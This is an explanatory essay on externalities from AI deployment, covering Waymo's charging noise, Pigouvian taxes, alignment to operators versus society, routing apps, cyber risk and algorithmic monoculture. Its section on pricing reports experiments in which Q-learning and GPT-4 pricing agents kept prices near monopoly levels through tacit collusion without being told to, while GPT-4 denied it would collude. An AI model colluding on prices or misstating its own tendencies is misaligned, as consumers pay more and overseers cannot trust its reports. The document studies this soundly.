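# Externalities from AI deployment and the collective-choice mechanisms for governing them

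## What is an externality, and when does deploying AI create one?

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity creates for people who did not agree to it and who neither pay nor receive compensation for it. Economists use the idea to explain why sensible decisions by individuals and firms can add up to too much of something harmful or too little of something useful. Running an AI system creates an externality when it affects people other than those who run it or buy its services, even when the system works properly. The people affected rarely agree on how much of the effect to accept, so governing an externality often requires a collective-choice mechanism, which is a procedure by which a group with conflicting preferences reaches one decision. Examples include votes, citizens' panels and bidding rules.

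In Santa Monica, California, the driverless-taxi company Waymo recharges 56 cars at two lots that operate around the clock next to houses and apartment buildings. Even when the cars work as intended, they hum and chirp as they back in and out of their bays, and neighbours complain that the noise and light make it hard to sleep, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *Waymo's noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026). One mother said under oath that noise from the lot near her building wakes her five-year-old son two to four nights a week, as Fox LA reported in *Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a 'public nuisance'*. Waymo denies that the lots are a nuisance. It has planted shrubs, switched off most car lights there and worked with federal regulators to soften the reversing beep. In July 2026 a judge ordered the lots to close from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. By mid-September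 a court had suspended that order pending Waymo's appeal, and the nuisance case was still headed to trial, as Hall (2026) reported in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*.

Waymo is the operator here, the organisation that runs the AI system and sets its goal. It is also the developer, because it built the driving software, but these roles often belong to different firms. A bank that screens loan applicants with a model bought from an AI laboratory is the operator, for example, and the laboratory is the developer. Waymo's customers are its passengers. The neighbours are outsiders, people affected by a deployment who are neither its operator nor its customers. A passenger's fare has to cover electricity, cars and staff, but it includes nothing for a child's lost sleep. The problem does not depend on how capable the software is, since a depot full of electric taxis with human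 drivers would also beep. Economists had described this kind of problem long before anyone built an AI system.

### From Pigou to AI

John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick wrote about the harmful side effects of private business in the nineteenth century, but they hesitated to recommend state intervention because they feared it could do more harm than the side effects themselves (Medema 2020). The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea its lasting form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared what an extra investment yields to the investor (its "private net product") with what it yields to everybody (its "social net product"). The two differ when someone serving a paying customer also helps or hurts third parties, and nobody can collect payment from those who gain or compensation for those who lose. In Pigou's examples, rabbits from a game preserve get onto a neighbour's fields,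 motor cars wear out the roads, and a factory in a residential quarter spoils the sites around it. The factory example closely resembles the Santa Monica case. Pigou thought that governments could correct the difference between private and social net product with taxes and subsidies.

The word "externality" came into use in the 1950s. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, say an AI system creates one whenever it affects others without their agreement and without compensation. They use the concept to distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever it does to others, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of everyone it affects. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers a longer list of possible externalities, from household water bills to cyberattacks, and acknowledges that economists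 do not share a single definition. Economists disagree most about effects on prices.

### How much deployment is too much

To see what goes wrong, suppose an operator runs q units of an AI service, such as hours of robotaxi driving. One more unit brings the operator a benefit of 100 − q dollars, which falls as q grows because the customers willing to pay the most come first. Each unit costs the operator $40 and does $20 of harm to outsiders.

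The operator adds units as long as the next one brings in more than it costs the operator, so it stops at the private optimum of 60 units, where 100 − q = 40. Each unit costs society as a whole $60, so the social optimum is 40 units, where 100 − q = 60. Every unit past the 40th costs society more than it is worth. This waste rises in a straight line from zero at 40 units to $20 at 60 units, where the benefit of a unit has fallen to $40. The total loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 20 × 20 = $200.

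| Units of service | Operator's gain | Harm to outsiders | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 40 | $1,600 | $800 | $800 |
| 60 | $1,800 | $1,200 | $600 |

Cutting back from 60 units to 40 costs the operator $200 and saves outsiders $400 in harm. A Pigouvian tax charges the operator, for each unit, the harm that one more unit does to others, which here is $20. Facing that tax, the operator would choose to stop at 40.

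At the social optimum, outsiders still suffer $800 of harm. Removing the rest would mean giving up services worth more than the damage they do. A complete ban would leave society with a net gain of zero, compared with $600 under no rule at all. But if each unit did more than $30 of damage, the harm at 60 units would exceed the operator's whole gain of $1,800, and a ban would be better than no rule. At $60 or more per unit, even the first unit would not be worth having. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to allow at all, while a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth running.

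Every dollar counts the same in these sums, whoever gains or loses it. Whether the operator owes the neighbours the remaining $800 is a question of fairness, and the social optimum is 40 units either way.

### How the effects reach outsiders

AI deployments affect outsiders by using up shared resources, damaging shared knowledge, putting people at risk, moving prices, and creating benefits the operator cannot charge for.

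A commons is a shared resource that is hard to fence off and that people can overuse. Fast chargers for electric cars in San Diego have become similar to one. Private companies own them, but any driver can use them, and since Waymo's fleet arrived some drivers have had to queue. One driver described waiting an hour, and finding three Waymos at a station with four spots (*Los Angeles Times*, *'They come in droves'*, 2026). The charging fee covers the electricity but does not compensate the next driver for the wait. Any motorist who charges at a busy hour makes the next one wait, and a fleet does so many times a day. If the charging companies raised their prices at busy hours until the queues vanished, heavy use would affect other drivers through prices instead of waits.

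Knowledge is different because using it does not use it up. De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, defines a public good as one that suppliers cannot restrict to particular consumers and that consumers do not exhaust by enjoying it. Anyone can read a Wikipedia article, and it remains for the next reader. The servers that deliver it are closer to a commons, and programs that collect material for AI models load them heavily. Bots accounted for 65% of the most expensive traffic on the sites of the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's host, according to an account in The Signpost (2025). The damage to the knowledge itself is slower, and it occurs even when chatbots answer correctly. They draw their answers from Wikipedia's articles, so fewer people visit the site, where they might correct an error, start editing or give money. The foundation reports that direct visits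 are already falling, according to *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Clubic, 2026).

Risk to others can be an externality even if no accident follows. On November 11, 2026, California's motor-vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Suspends All U.S. Freeway Operations After California Safety Ban* (2026). The company said the latest such incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Waymo has its own reasons to fix this failure, but the danger to road workers and other drivers is external, since they bear it without having bought a ride. A model can also create risk while working as designed. Faivre and Cen give the example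 of frontier models that make cyberattacks cheaper, with losses that fall mainly on the victims rather than the firm that released the model.

### Do losses through prices count?

A pecuniary externality is an effect on others that works only through market prices. If publishers switch to image generators, demand for illustration falls, and illustrators who never worked for those publishers earn less. Korinek and Balwit classify such wage losses as pecuniary externalities. Faivre and Cen write that replacing labour is "not itself an externality", though they think its wider effects may create externalities. The classification matters because it bears on whether falling wages are a reason to want less AI.

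Traditionally, economists do not count producers' losses from lower prices as externalities. Pigou called the opposite view a "somewhat specious fallacy". When a better method lowers the price of a product, buyers gain what the old producers lose. Counting only the loss would have meant making railways compensate canals and keeping out electric light to protect the gasworks. Suppose AI pushes the price of a translation from $100 down to $80. A translator who still sells 50 translations loses $1,000, and the clients gain $1,000. By contrast, nobody gains the sleep that neighbours lose to the noise in Santa Monica.

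*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) shows when this cancelling holds. In its model, a household's welfare depends on what it buys and on other variables, written z, that it must take as given, such as pollution. The analysis starts from an economy without taxes and adds a small tax. The resulting price changes help sellers exactly as much as they hurt buyers, so they drop out of the total and leave only the changes in z. If the tax does not change any z, it cannot improve on the market. The argument assumes that people and firms take prices as given and that prices reflect true costs.

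Some ordinary market outcomes, though, are z variables. When buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, for example, the average quality on the market is a z variable, because each seller's decision to enter or leave changes what all buyers can expect. Greenwald and Stiglitz concluded that price changes have real welfare effects wherever information is imperfect or markets are missing, which they said describes "for practical purposes, all economies". In such economies, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off.

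For workers, the important missing market is probably insurance. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter When Contingent Claims Markets Are Incomplete*, argued that price effects matter when people cannot buy the full range of contingent claims, which are contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. An illustrator, for example, cannot buy a policy against image generators halving the going rate. Such a policy would spread the risk in advance among people better able to bear it. Without it, a dollar lost by someone whose income has just collapsed can do more harm than the client's extra dollar does good. This does not justify taxing automation in general. Dávila and Korinek (2016), in *Fire-Sale Externalities*, found that in financial markets the price effects arising from incomplete insurance can take either sign, so the right correction may be a tax in one place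 and a subsidy in another.

Existing taxes are another complication. Faivre and Cen point out that a government can lose payroll tax revenue just when displaced workers need more support. Electricity bills near data centres are a mixed case. Some of the increase is an ordinary price rise from higher demand. But utilities also build capacity for forecast demand, and if data centres use less than expected, regulators may let the utility recover the cost from all its customers, including households that use no more power than before.

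A fall in wages alone is therefore weak evidence that society has too much AI. Anyone who wants to correct it on efficiency grounds has to identify the missing insurance, hidden information or existing tax that stops gains and losses from cancelling. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that a helpful tax exists, but not that a legislature would find and pass it. Concern for the people who lose is a separate argument for correcting the fall in wages.

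### Benefits that the operator cannot charge for

Pigou gave the helpful cases as much attention as the harmful ones. His examples include a lighthouse that guides ships that pay no toll and a lamp at a private door that lights the street. He considered scientific research "most important of all", since its practical uses often turn up in unexpected places. Korinek and Balwit expect similar benefits from AI tools for scientific discovery, which may be worth far more to society than to their developers.

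When deployment benefits outsiders, the market produces too little of it rather than too much. If each unit in the numerical example benefited outsiders by $20 instead of harming them by that amount, the operator would still stop at 60 units, while the social optimum would be 80. The loss would again be $200.

Waymo's cars may produce a benefit of this kind. The head of the California Bicycle Coalition told the *Los Angeles Times* that she regards the company's expansion as a gain for safety (*'I feel safer around a Waymo.'*, 2026), and cyclists pay Waymo nothing. According to Waymo's own figures, which Potter reports, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles. Only the protection of people outside the car is an externality. The *Los Angeles Times* article also quotes a legally blind woman in San Francisco who has taken 644 rides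 and describes the service as life-changing. Her benefit is not an externality, because she is a customer and Waymo already takes into account what she is willing to pay.

A remedy for the noise in Santa Monica could lose some of this if it cut the number of cars on the road. The July order restricted only the hours at the two lots, not the taxi service. The judge found no competent evidence that Waymo would have to stop carrying passengers at night, since it could use cars that had charged during the day.

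## Why does a system that serves its operator better not settle the conflict?

Better driving software would not reduce the noise from Waymo's charging lots in Santa Monica. Making a system more reliable usually means getting it to do what its operator wants, which is the problem of direct alignment. Korinek and Balwit divide that problem into three steps. The operator has to work out what it wants, convey this to the system, and get the system to act on it correctly. Any step can go wrong. In one of their examples, a man on his way to a party tells his phone to call Jon, meaning his brother Jonathan, but the phone calls and wakes his boss at 11 p.m.

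Two of their other examples show that a system can fail at direct alignment, or achieve it and still fail at social alignment. Ted builds a program that screens résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data, but the program picks up on names, addresses and schools and reproduces the bias already in the data. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted gets something he did not want. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise user engagement on a social network. It succeeds but also makes users much more politically polarised. Mark finds out and does not change the system. It does what he built it to do, so direct alignment holds while social alignment fails.

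Korinek and Balwit also tell Mark's story with a different ending, in which the polarisation dismays him. The software and its effects are the same, but the case now counts as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal. Better engineering would address that failure, but if Mark is indifferent to the polarisation, he already has what he wants and better engineering would only give him more of it. Ted's rejected applicants are also outsiders, and a program that followed Ted's wishes more closely would help them only because Ted happens to care about bias.

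If operators cared about everyone else as much as about themselves, direct alignment would be enough. Korinek and Balwit warn, however, that even an altruistic operator becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants and no democratic process can correct the mistake.

### Norms for the operator and norms for the system

Korinek and Balwit describe two ways of holding an AI system to society's norms, which include informal customs as well as laws. In one, which they call social alignment by extension, society binds the operator, and the operator controls the system. For example, a civilian may not kill, so a civilian may not program a robot to kill. This works fully only if the operator complies with society's norms and the system does what the operator wants. Better direct alignment helps only with the second condition. It can help a law-abiding bank keep its lending model from breaking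 the law by accident, but it doesn't stop a lawless bank from using an obedient model to break the law on purpose.

The other way is to impose norms on the system itself. If a company pursues profit regardless of the law, an enforceable requirement that its AI systems be unbiased leaves it less room to misbehave. Such a requirement can also be easier to check. Regulators once struggled to show whether individual loan officers were biased, and Korinek and Balwit think bias is easier to establish in an algorithm. The same norms guide well-meaning but inexperienced operators toward good practice. In Santa Monica, a regulator could forbid Waymo to move cars at the lots at night, or require driving software that prevents it. Nobody can fine software, though, so a person or company must still be responsible for meeting the norm.

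Both methods depend on a suitable norm existing. Surveillance used to take so much labour that governments reserved it for important targets, such as suspected major criminals, and legal limits on mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI has removed the need for much of that labour, so a law-abiding government with an obedient system could now do things that nobody had thought to prohibit. Sometimes there is no norm because society disagrees about what it wants. Norms also permit some harm. A company whose AI wins customers from a rival hurts the rival, but Korinek and Balwit still count the system as socially aligned if the company competes within the law.

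### From one user to many

Ted and Mark each run one system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes using AI as delegation. In "single/single" delegation, one person, or an institution united enough to act like one, hands a task to one system. In "multi/multi" delegation, many people with different aims hand tasks to many systems. Critch and Krueger found that most technical research on catastrophic AI risk had focused on single/single delegation, and they argue that studying only this case can be misleading. They write about the risk of human extinction, but their argument also applies to smaller harms.

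The "multiplicity thesis" is the prediction that once a method exists for making one powerful system obey one person, there will soon be incentives for more people and more systems to become involved. Outsiders want a share of control because the system can affect them. The creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never discussed this because they didn't expect it to work. They can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups have reasons to reproduce what they have seen. Secrecy or law could counter these incentives for a time, but if the thesis is right, the method will not stay confined to one person and one system for long.

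Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, considers an operation that people and AI systems carry out a million times, such as delegating a task or deploying a system in a new setting, where a single failure would be a catastrophe. To be just 55% confident that all million operations are safe, one needs about 99.99994% confidence in each, since p^1,000,000 = 0.55 gives p ≈ 0.9999994. This allows each operation about a six-in-ten-million chance of failing. If the chance were one in a million, confidence in the whole series would drop to 37%.

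This calculation is simplest if the failures are independent, but AI failures may not be, because copies of one model share flaws and strengths. If all million operations succeeded or failed together, 55% confidence in any one would be enough. Most real deployments probably lie between these cases, so 99.99994% is a demanding benchmark rather than an estimate of what safety requires.

Most externalities are also smaller than a single catastrophe, and they add up. Critch applies similar reasoning to gradual harms such as pollution. To keep the total damage from a million operations below 100 units, the average must stay below 0.0001 units per operation. (The post gives 0.00001, apparently a slip.) A developer who tests one use at a time can easily miss damage that small.

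### When good advice slows everyone down

Even when every system works perfectly, a large number of users can make one another worse off. In an example that goes back to Pigou, two roads run from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it takes 30 minutes if half the drivers use it and 60 if they all do. Each driver asks a navigation app for the fastest route. Each driver is the operator of their own app because they set its goal, and the other drivers are outsiders to that choice.

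The narrow road is faster than the other road unless everybody uses it, in which case both take 60 minutes. A perfect app therefore sends every driver down the narrow road, and everyone takes 60 minutes. If the drivers split evenly instead, half would still take 60 minutes and half would take 30, so the average would fall to 45 and nobody would be worse off. When a share x of the drivers use the narrow road, the average time is 60(1 − x) + 60x² minutes, which is lowest at x = ½.

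With 1,000 drivers on the narrow road, each one adds 3.6 seconds to everybody else's trip. Each person hardly notices the delay, but it adds up to about an hour of other people's time. The app leaves this hour out because its user does not bear it. More accurate traffic data would not help, since the app's forecast is already correct. An app that sent a tenth of the drivers down the wide road by mistake would cut the average trip to 54.6 minutes.

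Researchers call the ratio between the selfish result and the best possible one the price of anarchy. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3, which is the highest possible ratio for any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. Where travel times rise more steeply, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

An app company could recommend the even split, but a driver sent down the wide road could save half an hour by ignoring the advice or switching to a rival app. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) reviews research on this problem, including work on competing navigation platforms and drivers' incentives to follow their recommendations. The usual test is that no driver could gain by disobeying when the others obey. Advice that passes is called a correlated equilibrium, but the even split fails for a single trip on these two roads.

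If the same people drive every day, they could take turns on the narrow road and average 45 minutes each. The same review describes research on repeated routing, which finds that responses to people who deviate can sustain such efficient outcomes. A toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would also produce the even split, because the toll plus the 30-minute drive on the narrow road would equal the 60-minute drive on the wide one. Both solutions change drivers' incentives, which better forecasts cannot do.

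### A better service gets more use

Reliability can also affect how much AI people use. Critch expects reliability research mostly to bring deployment forward, without making the released products much more reliable. He thinks reliability matters so much to companies that one can roughly treat it as the only factor in when they release a product, and they release it once it is reliable enough.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system when its reliability and speed add up to a high enough score. If reliability becomes easier to achieve, the company will release a system that is more reliable and somewhat slower. Both men were judging how companies behave without data on actual releases. The answer matters to outsiders because total harm depends on both how much a system is used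 and how much harm each use causes.

The earlier example, in which the operator stopped at 60 units, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose better reliability raises the value of one more unit from 100 − q to 120 − q dollars, while the operator's cost per unit stays at $40. The operator expands to 80 units, where 120 − q = 40. The table shows the results if the improvement leaves the harm per unit unchanged and if it also reduces that harm.

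| Case | Units | Harm per unit | Total harm | Operator's gain | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 60 | $20 | $1,200 | $1,800 | $600 |
| After, same harm per unit | 80 | $20 | $1,600 | $3,200 | $1,600 |
| After, slightly less harm per unit | 80 | $16 | $1,280 | $3,200 | $1,920 |
| After, much less harm per unit | 80 | $12 | $960 | $3,200 | $2,240 |

When the harm per unit falls from $20 to $16, total harm still rises from $1,200 to $1,280, because use has grown by a third. Total harm would fall only if the harm per unit dropped below $15. Yet society's net gain more than triples, from $600 to $1,920, so blocking the improvement would be a mistake. The conflict remains because the operator is $1,400 better off while the outsiders are $80 worse off. The operator could compensate them for the extra harm many times over, but the improvement gives it no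 reason to.

The improvement does reduce the waste from overuse. At $16 of harm per unit, the social optimum is 64 units, so the operator runs 16 too many, compared with 20 too many before. The loss from this excess falls from $200 to $128. All of that reduction comes from the lower harm per unit. If the harm had stayed at $20, the operator would still have run 20 units too many, however valuable the service had become. An operator will pay to make its service more valuable, but it has much less reason to pay for reductions in harm to outsiders, which come free with the improvement in this example.

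### More capable AI and cyber risk

More capable AI does not always lead to more use, and it can make each failure worse. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from attackers. The key assumption is that the firm gives more capable systems wider access to its data and software before its controls have caught up. A break-in then does more damage. The firm's profit is

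(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

where α is the amount of deployment and d is spending on security. The capability of the AI is θ, and μ measures how ready the firm is to make use of it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, and λαθ is the damage a breach does to the firm. Good controls, such as limits on what each system can reach, make λ smaller.

When λθ is greater than 1, the firm benefits from spending on security, and its optimal deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). If λ is also greater than 1, optimal deployment falls as capability θ rises, until θ reaches λ. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. A firm with weak controls may respond to better AI by using less of it, because the extra security burden outweighs the extra productivity.

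Even a firm that holds back in this way can deploy too much from society's point of view. Breaches also hurt customers, business partners and others who depend on the firm's systems. In the model, outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar of breach damage to the firm. A planner who controlled both deployment and security would count the whole loss, which amounts to replacing λ with (1 + e)λ. A regulator who could only limit deployment would set it even lower, at θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ), because the firm would still spend too little on security. If either formula gives a negative number, the best level of deployment is zero.

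The table uses Choi's illustrative values for four industries, with θ and μ both set to 2. The planner's figures follow from the formula.

| Industry | λ | e | Firm's choice | Planner's choice | Regulator's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

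These numbers do not show that hospitals should stop using AI. Choi scaled λ to IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach in each industry but assumed the values of e. The model also leaves out benefits to outsiders, such as better care for patients. If outsiders bear part of the loss and receive none of the benefit, excessive deployment follows almost automatically.

As long as the regulator's limit is above zero, the gap between the firm's choice and that limit is e√(λθ), which grows as AI becomes more capable. With the values for financial services, doubling capability from 2 to 4 widens the gap from 1.58 to 2.24. Better controls narrow the gap by lowering λ. At a capability of 2, cutting λ from 1.25 to 1 reduces it from 1.58 to 1.41, but the firm also deploys more in response, and the expected loss to outsiders rises from 2.91 to 3.07. As in the earlier example, each unit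 of deployment does less harm but total harm rises, and society as a whole still gains.

### Accidents, rules and existing institutions

Reliability helps outsiders when the harm is an accident. Waymo and road workers both want the company's cars to stay out of construction zones. But Waymo has a commercial reason to improve its software only until the next improvement costs more than it saves the company, even if road workers would benefit from further improvement.

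Critch distinguishes accidents, in which a system does its task badly for the people it serves, from externalities, in which it causes problems for others. He thinks externalities are harder to detect and avoid, and that the hardest to avoid arise when systems interact, as when competing shops' pricing algorithms react to one another. In most legal systems, a harm is easier to define and punish when one party is responsible for it.

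Reliability also makes rules easier to follow. In a comment on Critch's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that most public demands on AI companies will be for systems with some property, such as fairness. To comply, a company has to train its system to behave that way and ensure that it keeps doing so in unfamiliar situations. Reliability research can show companies how to do both. Critch thinks technical research helps most by preparing for such demands. If a method for meeting a rule already exists, companies find it harder to claim that the rule is impossible to meet.

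In the same discussion, Christiano argued that existing institutions could use reliable AI to coordinate. Firms and governments could use it just as individuals do. Systems representing individual people could take part in markets and democracies, and AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements. Christiano did not think this would solve everything, but saw improving the relevant institutions as the main remedy and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

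Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant amounts to "turning up the volume" on what each person already wants. That does not automatically make society healthier, and it might hasten a destructive outcome. He wants AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, so other people should be able to see what the systems are doing and whether it is beneficial and fair. He also expects events to move too fast for people to monitor, and doubts that current legal norms could manage an economy full of powerful systems that each obey their own user.

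Both sides can cite historical examples, several of which Critch and Krueger had already collected. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to ban CFC production, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols have coordinated for decades without a formal hierarchy. On the other side, trading algorithms run by competing firms contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, and military tactics in the First World War lagged disastrously behind the weapons.

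The Montreal Protocol supports Christiano's confidence in institutions, but it does not suggest that reliable products are enough. A refrigerator that served its owner perfectly could still leak CFCs, and protecting the ozone layer took a treaty. Christiano and Critch agree that reliable AI would leave important problems unsolved. They disagree about whether institutions can adapt quickly enough and how much technical research could help them. Critch and Krueger make no prediction about the outcome. They recommend working out, before the world urgently needs the answer, how large numbers of people could safely delegate to many AI systems.

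## What happens when many operators deploy AI at the same time?

Every navigation app gave its user correct advice on the two roads into the city, but together the apps slowed everyone down, so testing any one app would not have revealed the problem. Firms that hand decisions to AI can affect one another in similar ways. Some of the most detailed experiments on this involve software that sets prices.

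### How pricing software can keep prices high

Suppose two shops sell similar products. Each can win customers by undercutting the other, so prices fall until neither shop would gain by changing its price alone. Economists call this point a Nash equilibrium, and the experiments below treat it as the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge more.

Two shops that compete day after day can also each keep prices high as long as the other does, and answer any cut with a cut of their own. If the losses from retaliation outweigh a day of extra sales, neither will cut first. Economists call this tacit collusion. It needs no agreement, so it largely escapes competition laws that target explicit deals.

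Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple software could discover this strategy by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of scores. For every combination of last round's prices and every price the program could charge next, the table holds an estimate of present and future profit. After each round the program updates one entry:

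new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, each table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs start by choosing prices at random and experiment less over time. Nobody instructs them to collude, and they cannot communicate.

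The researchers ran 1,000 simulated markets for each setting of the learning parameters. Profits settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, the other retaliated with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. High prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers tested programs that gave less weight to future profits. When they lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits to 16%, as one would expect if the threat of retaliation had been holding prices up. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew but remained substantial with three or four.

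The programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about 590 days at one price change a minute. Prices began to rise well before then, but few shops would accept such a long training period.

Germany's petrol stations provide evidence from a real market, because the country publishes their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They could not see which stations used it, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures jumped within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

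Stations that buy new software might differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted. Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, reports that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. A margin is the gap between price and cost, so the price at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage. Assad and colleagues found that margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

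This pattern points to weaker competition, since software that merely forecast demand better should have helped a lone station too. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted it. They also did not know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If so, a common supplier could have coordinated prices without the programs learning to do so separately.

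### Language models as price setters

Language models remove the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy received both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next turn. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

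The researchers compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One added a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, and the other repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. With the product's cost set at 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. The reminder led to an average price of 1.69. The profitability wording, which would look harmless to most shopkeepers, led to still higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

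To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Across 3,024 trials, the next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. Notes about price wars therefore help keep prices up, but only modestly. Questioning the model beforehand would not have exposed the problem, because GPT-4 answered no when asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

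The tendency persisted when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. Profits ended a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

Such prices hurt people who never dealt with the software's operator. If one seller's software keeps its price high, a rival can charge its own customers more too. This is a pecuniary externality because it works through market prices, but here the gains and losses do not fully cancel. A customer willing to pay 1.60 for a product that costs 1 to supply would buy it at 1.47 but not at 1.79. At the higher price, the buyer and seller together lose a trade worth 0.60, and nobody else gains that amount.

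Newer tests show that the result depends heavily on the set-up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a more competitive market, in which two firms sell identical products and the cheaper one takes every customer. They first paired seven conventional learning algorithms with one another and with copies of themselves, making 28 markets. After ten million rounds, 25 had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. Two copies of it kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling.

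Language models kept prices high even in this market when they set a price every round from a raw record of past prices, including the rival's. Models that worked from a summary and chose a range of likely prices every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price when they faced one another. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, one model sometimes held a high price while the other sold just below it, and both prices stayed above cost. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what drives the price.

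Differences between sellers may also protect buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that such differences generally reduce high prices, although a larger and a smaller model can become leader and follower and keep prices up. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two firms used different instructions, but the firm whose model had the reminder about lower prices earned more. That gives each firm a reason to choose the more competitive wording.

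Fish and colleagues acknowledge that these simulations are simple. Real markets have more products and sellers, and their costs change. Real markets can also offer more ways to collude. The researchers cite an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models were able to communicate and did so to fix prices. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative-AI pricing tools. The simulations show that language models can keep prices high without being told to. The petrol study suggests that pricing software has weakened competition in at least one real market, but it concerns software from 2017 and does not show how often language models would do the same.

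### When everyone relies on the same judgement

Firms can also harm one another by making the same mistakes. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that several firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's previous method.

Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Chance decides which firm picks first. A firm's own recruiter spots her 60% of the time, and a commercial screening model spots her 80% of the time. Any method that misses her ranks her last. Recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes, but two copies of the model make the same ones. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

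| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| The model | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the model, whatever its rival does. But if both adopt it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 42% when both relied on recruiters, and her chance of being rejected by both rises from 16% to 20%. When both firms use recruiters, the firm that picks second may correct the other's mistake, which can't happen when both use the same model. The best arrangement is one recruiter and one model, which would leave her without a job only 8% of the time, but neither firm wants to be the one with the recruiter. In this example, a model more than 84% accurate would make up for the lost second opinion, and two firms using it would do better than two using recruiters.

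Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models fail in different cases. In 2025 Elliot Kim and three colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers chosen at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which makes a mix of suppliers a weaker safeguard than it appears. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, so the 60% figure does not directly measure how often deployed systems would fail together.

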